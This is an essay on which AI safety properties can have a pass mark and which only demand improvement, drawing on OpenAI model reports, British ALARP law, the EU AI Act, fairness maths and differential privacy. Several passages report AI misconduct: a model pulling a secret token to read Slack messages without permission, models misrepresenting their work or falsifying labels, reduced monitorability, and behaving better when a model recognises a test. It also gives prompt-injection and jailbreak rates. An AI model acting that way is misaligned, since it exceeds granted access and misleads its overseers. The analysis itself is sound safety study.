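# Which AI Safety Properties Admit a Pass Threshold and Which Require Continual Improvement

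## What it means to pass a safety criterion and what it means to keep improving

AI safety criteria are the requirements that developers, regulators and independent raters use to judge whether an AI system is safe enough to train, release or use. Some have a stated level that counts as enough, so a system can pass or fail them. Others require better results without a stated end point. The same document often contains both kinds. One example is OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which the company published on 3 September, the day it released the language model GPT-6 Astra.

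OpenAI writes that Astra "meets our Critical threshold" for cybersecurity. The company defines this threshold in its Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous abilities. Roughly, a Critical model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model either meets this definition or doesn't, though people could disagree about how many systems count as "many".

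Five of the overview's seven points are comparisons, and another describes a monitoring system. OpenAI says Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol", the previous model (a jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model past its refusals). It also says Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", where alignment loosely means that a model does what its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set. OpenAI doesn't say what level of robustness or alignment would be enough, so a reader can't tell whether Astra has reached it, or whether Sol already had.

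The cybersecurity point rests on a threshold criterion, a safety criterion with a stated level, or pass mark, that counts as enough. The alignment point rests on an improvement criterion, a demand for better results with no stated level at which the work is finished. "Better than Sol" is a relative grade because it depends as much on the system chosen for comparison as on Astra.

The cybersecurity threshold is a slightly unusual pass mark because reaching it is undesirable. Critical is the level of dangerous capability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are required. A model therefore meets the safety criterion if it stays below Critical or has the safeguards required at that level.

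A new model can also be less safe than its predecessor in some respects. OpenAI reports that Astra's monitorability, meaning how reliably an overseer can catch misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions, "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". The company released Astra anyway, reasoning that it was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. That may well have been a sensible trade, but a pure improvement criterion sets no level below which a model fails, and nobody outside the company can say how much further monitorability would have had to fall to stop the release.

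### Property, measure, pass mark, decision

When people say that a model "passed on safety", they tend to conflate four things. The first is the property they care about. The second is the measure, the number or judgement that stands in for that property in a test. The third is the pass mark, and the fourth is the decision that follows, whether to release, restrict, retrain or shelve the model.

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent reading it will obey them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two measures of resistance to this attack. Astra resisted the company's own automated attacker in 99.79% of queries. On 1,810 attacks curated by the testing firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed was 8.5%. Part of the gap comes from counting fifteen attempts instead of one,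 since a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt gives a 1 − 0.9979¹⁵, or about 3%, chance of at least one failure in fifteen independent attempts. The rest presumably comes from different attacks and settings. With a pass mark of "under 5% failures", the same model would pass on the first measure and fail on the second.

A measure can exist without a pass mark. Less than three months after releasing a model with reduced monitorability, OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on shared limits, starting with one on whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company suggested perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as one yardstick. The common benchmarks did not yet exist.

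A developer can also apply a bar without publishing a measure for it. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain's remarks did not specify a level or a test. The bar may have been the previous model, since the new one reportedly showed more deceptive behaviour.

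The pass mark doesn't determine what a company does with a model either. In August, when OpenAI could say only that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, it was already scaling up its testing of safeguards. After concluding that Astra was at the Critical level, OpenAI still planned to make it available, at first limiting the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. Another company could agree that the model was at the Critical level and keep it in-house.

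Releasing a model is a yes-or-no decision, even when the only safety criterion is improvement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to outside customers. The reviewers have to treat some level of alignment as enough at the time, or no model would ever be released. A criterion is a threshold criterion, rather than an improvement criterion, if someone wrote that level down beforehand in a form that others could check.

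### Three ways to lack an endpoint

Improvement criteria lack a finishing line for quite different reasons, and what anyone can do about it depends on the reason.

For some safety properties, the ideal is clearly zero failures, but nobody expects to reach it. In OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, the share of queries in which the model resisted the attack rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Failures fell by a factor of about eighteen, but the model still failed on roughly one in every 480 queries. A developer could set a tolerable failure rate as the pass mark, so leaving the property without an endpoint is a choice.

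In other cases the test itself changes. OpenAI's older tests of how models handle harmful requests became too easy to show further progress, so the company introduced harder ones, built around cases that its existing models got wrong. It also retired two prompt-injection tests because recent models scored so close to the top that the results no longer distinguished them. Scores of 95% before and after such a change are hard to compare because the questions differ. Any pass mark would need a date, a version of the test and a commitment to test again.

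Sometimes nobody can say what fully achieving a safety aim would mean. OpenAI, for example, describes the aim of its alignment training as "judgment that generalizes to new situations". In one of its simulations of coding work, a user asked the model, Astra, to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI's monitor flagged this at the second-highest level of severity because the user had not explicitly permitted Astra to extract the token. Many engineers would agree with the monitor, but some would have been annoyed if the model had stopped to ask. There is no agreed description of a model that gets every such case right, including cases nobody has thought of yet, so a pass mark can only apply to the parts of alignment that people have managed to define.

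A single requirement may combine a minimum standard with an open-ended ideal. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It is easy to check whether the documentation exists, but it may be less rigorous than a safety case for an aircraft or a nuclear plant. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". A thin document would meet the minimum standard, so that standard achieves little unless somebody also judges the document's content.

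### Does a claim of safety need a way to fail?

Manheim (2023), in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, comes close to denying that "safer than before" is a claim about safety at all. He argues that engineers verify a product by checking it against requirements, which only makes sense if the product could fail to meet them. For example, the maker of a metal rod rates it for a certain load, duration and temperature range. Testers apply the load, and the rod passes if it stays within the permitted limits. The same rod may pass for one use and fail for another.

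Language models had nothing comparable. Nobody had specified what they must and must not do, or where people must not use them. Red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, at best covers known kinds of failure. Manheim concluded that until a standard exists, a model is not even "partly safe", and efforts to verify its safety are "meaningless".

Commenters on the post refuted the strong version of this claim. One noted that if the standard for the rod didn't exist, a car with the same rod in it would be exactly as safe. Fitting an unrated rod would still be foolish, but only because the builder wouldn't know whether it was safe. Another pointed out that no standard exists for grizzly bears, yet people still talk sensibly about when a bear is safe. A third cited the Alignment Research Center, whose testers had tried and failed to get GPT-4 to do dangerous things. Their failure is some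 evidence that getting it to do them is hard, with or without a standard.

Manheim partly conceded, writing that perhaps the title should have been about claims, because nobody can claim that a system is safe without being able to say in what specific ways it might be unsafe. He was mainly objecting to people who call a model safe when they mean only that no one has yet convinced them it will hurt anybody.

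In another reply, one commenter wrote that safety for a building means not collapsing, which engineers can break down into things like the strength of a beam. The commenter argued that a general-purpose language system can do harm in as many ways as language can, so its list of failures would have to cover every type of harm. Manheim answered that building safety also includes radon, air quality and the size of fire exits, and that a harder problem does not excuse having no risk model at all.

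He is right that a long list is still a list. But a building has a known use, whereas developers released language models and waited for people to find uses for them, as another commenter observed. No list of harms will be complete under those conditions, so a pass covers only the harms listed. This seriously limits the claim "the model is safe", but it matters much less for a narrower claim, such as "the model refused this kind of request in all of a thousand attempts".

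Manheim's narrow claim also requires only a definition of failure, not a pass mark. OpenAI reports that in a set of coding tasks Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. To count those cases, the company had to define misrepresentation, which includes, for example, falsely reporting that the model had completed an action. It therefore had a definition of failure, but not a limit on how much failure is acceptable. An improvement criterion can be meaningful on these terms, but "better aligned" alone is not meaningful until someone specifies the kinds of failure it covers.

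### Five questions for sorting properties

Whether a property suits a threshold or an improvement criterion depends largely on the answers to five questions. These questions are a working tool and have no official standing.

1. Can people define failure in advance? If two competent testers would disagree about whether a given output is a failure, a pass rate has little meaning.
2. Can testers measure the property with an error smaller than the margin? A score of 99.2% against a pass mark of 99% proves nothing if the measurement is only good to within a point either way.
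3. Is there a reason to put the mark there? A natural gap or an argued limit on harm will do, and a round number won't.
4. Will a pass stay valid? A new version of the system, a new attacker or a new use can undo it.
5. Can the score rise without safety rising? People who aim at a measure often find ways to move it that leave the property where it was.

Encryption of stored model weights is a fairly easy case because failure is simple to define. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who has them can run it. OpenAI lists encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, among its protections for Astra. A stored copy fails if it is unencrypted, or if it uses a weaker cipher or a shorter key than the rule requires. The measurement is close to exact for any one file. Errors come from the inventory, because an auditor may overlook a copy.

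There is also a good reason for where the threshold is set. An old 56-bit key has about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible values, and a machine that tries 10¹⁸ keys a second can try them all in less than a tenth of a second. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and the same machine would need more than 10⁵¹ years. The gap is so large that nobody needs to argue over exactly where between them the threshold should be. A pass lasts until someone makes a new copy or finds a flaw in the cipher, and the check is easy to repeat.

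The score can still rise without safety improving. A company can encrypt every file but leave the keys where an intruder who gets the files will also find them. A computer also ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model. "Every stored copy has approved encryption" is a fine threshold criterion, but meeting it doesn't mean that nobody can steal the weights.

Honesty is less suited to a pass threshold on nearly every count. Some failures of honesty are clear. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model gets a task that would normally need a search tool, but the tool is unavailable, and the model either admits this in its final message or doesn't. But a model can also mislead by emphasis, by omission, or by sounding surer than it should, and testers will disagree about those cases.

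The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. Sol's failure rate was four times Astra's in the coding tasks, ten times in the search-tool test, and around two hundred times when the evaluation firm Apollo Research tested for falsified data labels. Astra did better in all three, which is some evidence that it is more honest, but the estimates of how much more differ by a factor of fifty. OpenAI also picked the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, and it doesn't expect the rates to match those in ordinary use.

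There is also no obvious place to set the pass mark. One misleading statement in a thousand might be acceptable when a model makes travel plans but not when it writes up a safety test. A pass could stop being valid when the model is updated or given an unfamiliar kind of task. The score can also improve without the model becoming more honest. A model that makes fewer definite claims will say fewer false things, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it, which is partly why Apollo concluded so little from the low rates it found.

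Honesty as a whole therefore needs an improvement criterion, though part of it can have a pass threshold. A developer could require that a model say when its search tool is missing in at least 999 out of 1,000 such runs, and testers could check this. The developer would then need to explain to people why it tolerates one silent failure in 1,000 runs but not two.

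## How much risk is acceptable: fixed limits and the duty to keep reducing risk

British safety regulators had to justify tolerable failure rates, measured in deaths, long before AI developers did. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned nuclear power station. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable, and he thought they should be based on public opinion. According to HSE, describing industrial risk as "tolerable" was new at the time.

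Engineering alone can't supply such a number. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes three ways of justifying one. The first is that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, which leads to a fixed limit. The second compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. The third requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. HSE found fault with each on its own. Fixed limits push people towards decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, and cost comparisons put no ceiling on risk. A pure state-of-the-art rule would require furniture factories to install the clean rooms used in medicine factories. British practice therefore mixes all three.

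### The zones of British safety law

HSE treats a risk above its upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions such as emergency crews saving lives. The limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Below 1 in a million per year, HSE calls the risk broadly acceptable and requires little beyond cheap and obvious precautions. Between these levels, people may run the risk for its benefits only once they have made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

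HSE chose one in a million because it is very small compared with the ordinary risk of dying, which averages about one in a hundred per year over a lifetime. It based the upper limits on the activities that are hardest to control and on international agreements. For accidents that kill many people at once, HSE based its limit on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger there, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE therefore says the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 per year. Nobody proved that this is exactly the right figure, but it has authority because accountable people examined a real case in public and accepted the risk.

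HSE also warned that its figures were guidelines, not "rigid benchmarks". Industry uses them widely, but some consultants think it does not always use them well. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues titled their paper on the subject *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

The test for "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 court case, Edwards v. National Coal Board. An employer weighs a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and must take the precaution unless these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 is not. Unlike in an ordinary cost–benefit test, a precaution can be compulsory even if its costs exceed its benefits. HSE has no formula for "gross", but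 one of its rules of thumb sets the limit at costs of three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Over the plant's 25-year life, the expected number of deaths is 20 × 0.00001 × 25 = 0.005. At HSE's 2003 value of £1,336,800 per death prevented, preventing those deaths is worth £6,684. Including the injuries brings the total to £9,283. With a disproportion factor of ten, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the danger.

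A £60,000 fix would therefore probably be compulsory, even though it would cost more than six times what its benefit is worth on HSE's figures. The company could probably refuse a fix that cost £500,000. A £200,000 fix is harder to judge, because it is only about twice the ceiling and HSE warns that the inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the true chance of an explosion were 1 in 10,000, the ceiling would rise to about £930,000.

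A worker who would die in any such explosion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by one each year, which is a hundredth of the upper limit. The plant therefore easily meets the limit for this hazard, but the company still has to spend the money.

That duty ends when the next reduction in risk would cost too much, which can happen at quite different levels of risk in different plants. HSE's list of "fallacies" about ALARP includes the belief that it means continually raising standards. HSE treats deciding whether something is safe enough as separate from seeking improvement. Employers may relax their controls if good evidence shows that a hazard is smaller than they thought. ALARP is therefore better described as a threshold criterion with a moving pass mark than as a pure improvement criterion.

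### Poisons with and without a harmless dose

Under its older rules on chemicals in workplace air, HSE chose between a fixed limit and a duty to keep reducing exposure based on whether toxicologists could identify a dose at which they observed no harm. For substances where they could, HSE set an exposure standard with a safety margin, at a level where breathing the substance day after day posed minimal risk. An employer who kept to that standard had generally done enough.

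For many carcinogens, nobody could identify a safe dose. Regulators instead set a maximum at the level that was reasonably practicable in the work where exposure was hardest to control, and employers also had to reduce exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable. Britain has since merged these maximums with the limits based on a safe dose, but according to HSE's *Workplace exposure limits*, employers must still keep exposure to carcinogens as low as reasonably practicable. An employer can therefore be in breach even when an air sample is under the limit, for instance if a cheap extractor hood would have halved the exposure.

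Most of the disputed AI properties look more like the carcinogens. Nobody has identified a rate of successful jailbreaks below which they do no harm, so there is still reason to reduce the rate after a limit has been met.

### Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, combines limits and duties in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These rules don't apply yet. *Article 9* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a start date of 2 August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

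The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to manage risks so that the residual risk, which remains after safeguards are in place, "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The passage includes no numerical limit and doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable. Presumably the provider decides first, and an authority may disagree later.

Providers must also eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. Read literally, this is stricter than ALARP. A provider that could halve a small risk for €50 million can't plead gross disproportion, because the cost doesn't make the measure technically infeasible. But Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate through design or by giving users technical information, so a provider could argue that cost still matters.

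The Commission's original draft of the EU AI Act required risk to be reduced as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called the draft's approach to acceptable risk "unworkable" and argued for reasonableness and cost-benefit tests. Legislators softened the wording but put no explicit cost test in this passage. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes linking the Act's idea of acceptable residual risk to ALARP. This reading would give the duty a usable stopping point, but courts may not follow it.

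Article 9 also requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but it leaves the numbers to them. A provider of hiring software might decide before testing that the tool must wrongly reject fewer than 2% of qualified applicants. Another provider could set the threshold at 20%, and a critic would have to argue that this is unsuitable for hiring.

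Under Article 15, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so a buyer can check that figure even while people disagree about what "appropriate" means. If the provider declares 95% accuracy and the system turns out to be 88% accurate, it has fallen short of the declared figure. Technical standards may eventually supply more of the numbers that Article 15 leaves out.

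These duties change over time partly because Article 8 requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Suppose a company starts selling a hiring tool in 2028 that wrongly rejects 6% of qualified applicants, when the best generally known methods wrongly reject about 5%. By 2031, ordinary methods wrongly reject only 1%. A new product with a 6% error rate would then be very hard to defend, even though nobody has amended the law. The provider of the old tool would at least have to consider the new methods, because Article 9 requires a continuous process with regular review.

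It is less clear whether a developer has to adopt them. British practice suggests some limits. HSE accepts that upgrading an old plant to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, and it doesn't enforce a higher standard just because a few employers have adopted it. The phrase "generally acknowledged" may well limit the duty similarly, so that competitors wouldn't have to adopt one developer's unpublished technique.

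A duty to match the state of the art also requires no more than the industry's best current practice. If every provider is bad at preventing some harm, each can meet the duty while exposing people to a risk that a fixed limit would forbid.

### Risk thresholds for the most capable models

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems should state the largest probability and severity of harm they will accept. They reason that these companies accept risks anyway. For example, a company whose release makes it 0.01% more likely that somebody acquires a biological weapon has accepted that increase, whether or not anyone there wrote it down.

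Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for developers to see a risk estimate first and then decide it is acceptable. It also lets them compare different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, and divide their safety budget accordingly. They remain free to choose their safeguards, which matters because today's best safeguard may be obsolete in a year.

The main difficulty is estimating the risk. Suppose a company will accept at most 50 expected deaths a year from a model, and estimates the chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people at 1 in 100,000 per year. That makes ten expected deaths a year, so the model passes. If the chance is really 1 in 10,000, the figure is 100 and the model fails. Past incidents provide little data to show which estimate is right, and a company that wants to release the model has a motive to choose the lower one. Koessler and colleagues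 suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require several outside assessors who each judge only one step on the way to the harm.

Copying a limit from another industry doesn't solve the problem. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year, but they agree much less about disasters. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion per year for fixed installations and tunnels. Some of this 100,000-fold difference may come from what each limit covers, since a limit on one narrow kind of accident should be lower than a limit on all kinds together.

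Assessing an AI model's risk also requires choosing what to compare the model with. If companies count only the risk that their own models add to what competitors' models already allow, every company can behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Until risk estimates improve, a risk threshold should inform a decision but not settle it. This is a sensible response to bad estimates, but it gives up part of the benefit of a fixed limit, because a company that may overrule its limit when it has a good reason can also persuade itself to do so without one.

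A later survey found a similar mix of support and doubt. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. They supported all three parts of the British structure: a limit above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), a level below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and an ALARP rule between them (0.90). But the statement that crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment, scored 0.00. It was not among the five most divisive statements, so the score probably reflects hesitation more than a split between supporters and opponents.

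Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (1.56). Letting AI companies alone set thresholds scored lowest (−1.43), and letting governments alone set them also scored poorly (−0.42), while panels of several stakeholders scored 1.08. Respondents also expected companies to play down risks to stay under the limit (1.44) and thought reliable methods of estimating risk were lacking (1.23).

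The survey had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, so its results can't show that they are. The results are better evidence of which kinds of threshold experts prefer, assuming there will be some. Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper, and several of the survey's statements closely follow that paper's proposals, so the survey and the paper aren't fully independent.

### Fairness: limits that conflict with one another

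Making one person safer can put another at more risk. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives the example of a site that replaces bulk storage of a hazardous substance with drums. The change makes people nearby safer but puts the workers who change the drums at more risk, and the company has to subtract that added risk from the benefit. This problem is severe for fairness in automated decisions.

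The best-known pass mark for fairness is the American four-fifths rule, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral procedure works against the group. Suppose a screening tool accepts 60% of men and 45% of women. The ratio is 45/60 = 0.75, so the tool fails, and it would have to accept at least 48% of women to pass.

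With 100 applicants of each sex, accepting three more women would be enough to meet the 0.80 threshold. Accepting only 56 men would also meet it, since 45/56 is just over 0.80, but no more women would be accepted. The result also depends on whether acceptances or rejections are compared. A tool that accepts 98% of men and 95% of women has an acceptance ratio of 0.97, well above the threshold, but it rejects women two and a half times as often as men.

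Failing the test has never been illegal in itself. An employer can defend a procedure as job-related and necessary for the business, and an applicant can answer that a less discriminatory alternative was available. An employer that passes can still be challenged, because smaller gaps can count when they are statistically and practically significant. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing liability for disparate impact, the legal theory behind the rule. The order did not change the provision Congress added to the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so applicants could still sue. The rule now serves mostly as a warning sign for employers and as evidence in private lawsuits.

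Reasonable people define fairness in several ways, and a tool usually can't meet every definition. Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) examines tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It considers the case where such a tool flags people as high risk in two groups with different rates of reoffending.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
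| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But somebody in group A who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get a flag as somebody like that in group B. Chouldechova showed that this follows from arithmetic. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flags that are correct and *m* the share of reoffenders missed, then the share of non-reoffenders flagged is

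p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

When *v* and *m* are the same for both groups and *p* differs, the result must also differ, unless the tool makes no false flags or catches nobody. Flagging 16 non-reoffenders in group B instead of four would bring both groups to 20%, but then only half of group B's flags would be correct.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They set three requirements. Scores must match actual rates in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The average score of reoffenders, *x*, must be the same in both groups, as must the average score of everyone else, *y*.

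If scores match actual rates of reoffending, a group's scores add up to its number of reoffenders. For group A that gives 50*x* + 50*y* = 50, so *y* = 1 − *x*. For group B it gives 20*x* + 80*y* = 20, so *y* = (1 − *x*)/4. Both equations hold only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximate equality requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates of reoffending.

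Improving the tool reduces the harm. If 95% of flags were correct and the tool caught 95% of reoffenders, it would wrongly flag 5% of non-reoffenders in group A and 1.25% in group B. The gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to under four, but the ratio would still be four to one. The tool would now meet a pass mark of "no more than five points apart" but would fail a four-fifths rule for wrongful flags as badly as before. So people can set a pass mark for fairness, but they first have to decide which inequality matters most in that use, and they can't determine that by testing.

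### Stopping at the limit, or never being in breach

Critics of fixed limits say that people stop trying to improve once they meet them. An employer whose tool accepts 48% of women and 60% of men just meets the four-fifths rule, so the rule gives it little reason to look for a fairer tool. Death rates in British workplaces are some evidence against this worry. In 1999/2000 the annual risk of death was 1 in 21,438 in construction, about a twentieth of HSE's upper limit, and 1 in 388,565 in services. But HSE set the limit with the most dangerous work in mind, so most industries would probably have been well under it anyway.

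It is better to keep the duty to reduce risk in force below the limit, as Britain does with carcinogens. The duty also helps protect people whose risk is far above the average. In the late 1990s, the public's average risk of death from gas was 1 in 1,510,000 per year, already in the broadly acceptable zone, yet HSE kept enforcing safety checks because some landlords skipped them and put their tenants at much greater risk.

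The opposite complaint is that a duty to keep improving doesn't define what counts as a breach. A developer can always say that it is working on the problem, even if a regulator thinks it should have done more. British law partly addresses this by requiring the employer to prove that a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate. HSE admits that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors count in that judgement.

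In most cases HSE avoids the calculation by relying on established good practice. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, HSE expects one even if people use the machine only briefly, and an inspector can check for it. A list of specific precautions makes the open-ended duty enforceable, and regulators and industry revise the list as they learn.

Much less of that list exists for advanced AI. Where there is no relevant good practice, as with a new technology, HSE goes back to first principles and compares the risk with the cost of reducing it. For the chemical plant, that comparison started from an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000. A developer that can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe even to within a factor of ten can't show that a precaution would be grossly disproportionate. Under a strict reading of ALARP, it would therefore have to take the precaution.

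## Properties that can be proved

A mathematical proof is the strongest form of a pass because it covers every case that meets its assumptions, while a test covers only the cases somebody tried. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting program returns a list in the right order, whatever list it receives. But a program that always returns an empty list also meets that requirement, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

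### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists use "safety" in a narrower sense than AI developers do. *Defining Liveness* (Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, and a property as a set of permitted runs. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. "The two lights at this crossing are never green together" is a safety property, because once both lights have been green together, even for a second, it has been violated.

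A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite part of a run. "Every waiting car eventually gets a green light" is an example. A driver who has waited an hour can't prove a violation, because the light might change in the next minute. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of individual runs combines a safety property and a liveness property.

The distinction between safety and liveness properties is different from the one between threshold and improvement criteria, though liveness properties somewhat resemble improvement criteria. A developer's promise to fix a problem eventually is as hard to show broken as the traffic light's guarantee that every car will get its turn. But a system still either passes or fails a liveness property. An engineer can prove the guarantee from the design of the lights, and no further work is needed. An improvement criterion, by contrast,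 can be easy to violate. "Each release must fail less often than the last" has no end point, yet a single release that doesn't improve violates it.

The comparison is most useful for deadlines. "Every car gets a green light within three minutes" is a safety property because a driver with a stopwatch can show a violation. Similarly, a regulator can turn "keep reducing successful jailbreaks" into a threshold criterion by changing it to "halve them by June".

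Alpern and Schneider's scheme covers only properties that a single run can satisfy or violate, so it doesn't cover failure rates, which depend on many runs. It also doesn't cover the two best-known guarantees for machine learning, differential privacy and certified robustness. Differential privacy compares what a system does with what it would have done if its training dataset had been slightly different, and certified robustness does the same for its input.

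### Differential privacy: a proof with an adjustable strength

Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and repeat them, including personal details. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the finished model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. A training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

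Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of any result, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. Smaller values mean more privacy.

Suppose someone examines a model trained with (ε, δ)-differential privacy to find out whether a particular medical letter was in its training data. Ignoring δ, examining the model can raise their odds that it was by at most a factor of e^ε.

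| ε | Odds multiply by at most | A 50% suspicion rises to at most | A 1% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At ε = 10 the theorem is as true as at ε = 0.1, but it promises almost nothing.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a billion-parameter language model that Google trained from the start with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts a model to predict a batch of text better. For VaultGemma, the engineers limited how much each sequence could contribute to an adjustment, then added enough random noise to obscure any one contribution. They did this 100,000 times, with about 518,000 sequences in a typical batch, and used accounting software to calculate the total privacy loss.

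They also gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each of about a million training text samples and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even approximate, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some.

Privacy made the model less capable. It scored 11% on a set of trivia questions, against 40% for the similar-sized Gemma 3, and Sinha and colleagues put its overall usefulness at about the level of non-private models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that it also gets more facts wrong, with an average factual score of 39.5% on science topics, against 50.4% for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

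The guarantee protects a single sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Under the standard rule for groups of records, seven copies raise the limit from ε = 2 to ε = 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 1.2 million. The guarantee weakens in the same way for someone whose phone number appears on many web pages.

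Delta matters as well, because even a tiny δ may be too large for a huge dataset. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion sequences. A process that published each sequence with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ would stay within δ, yet on average it would publish one or two of them in full. Google's method doesn't leak whole records at random like this.

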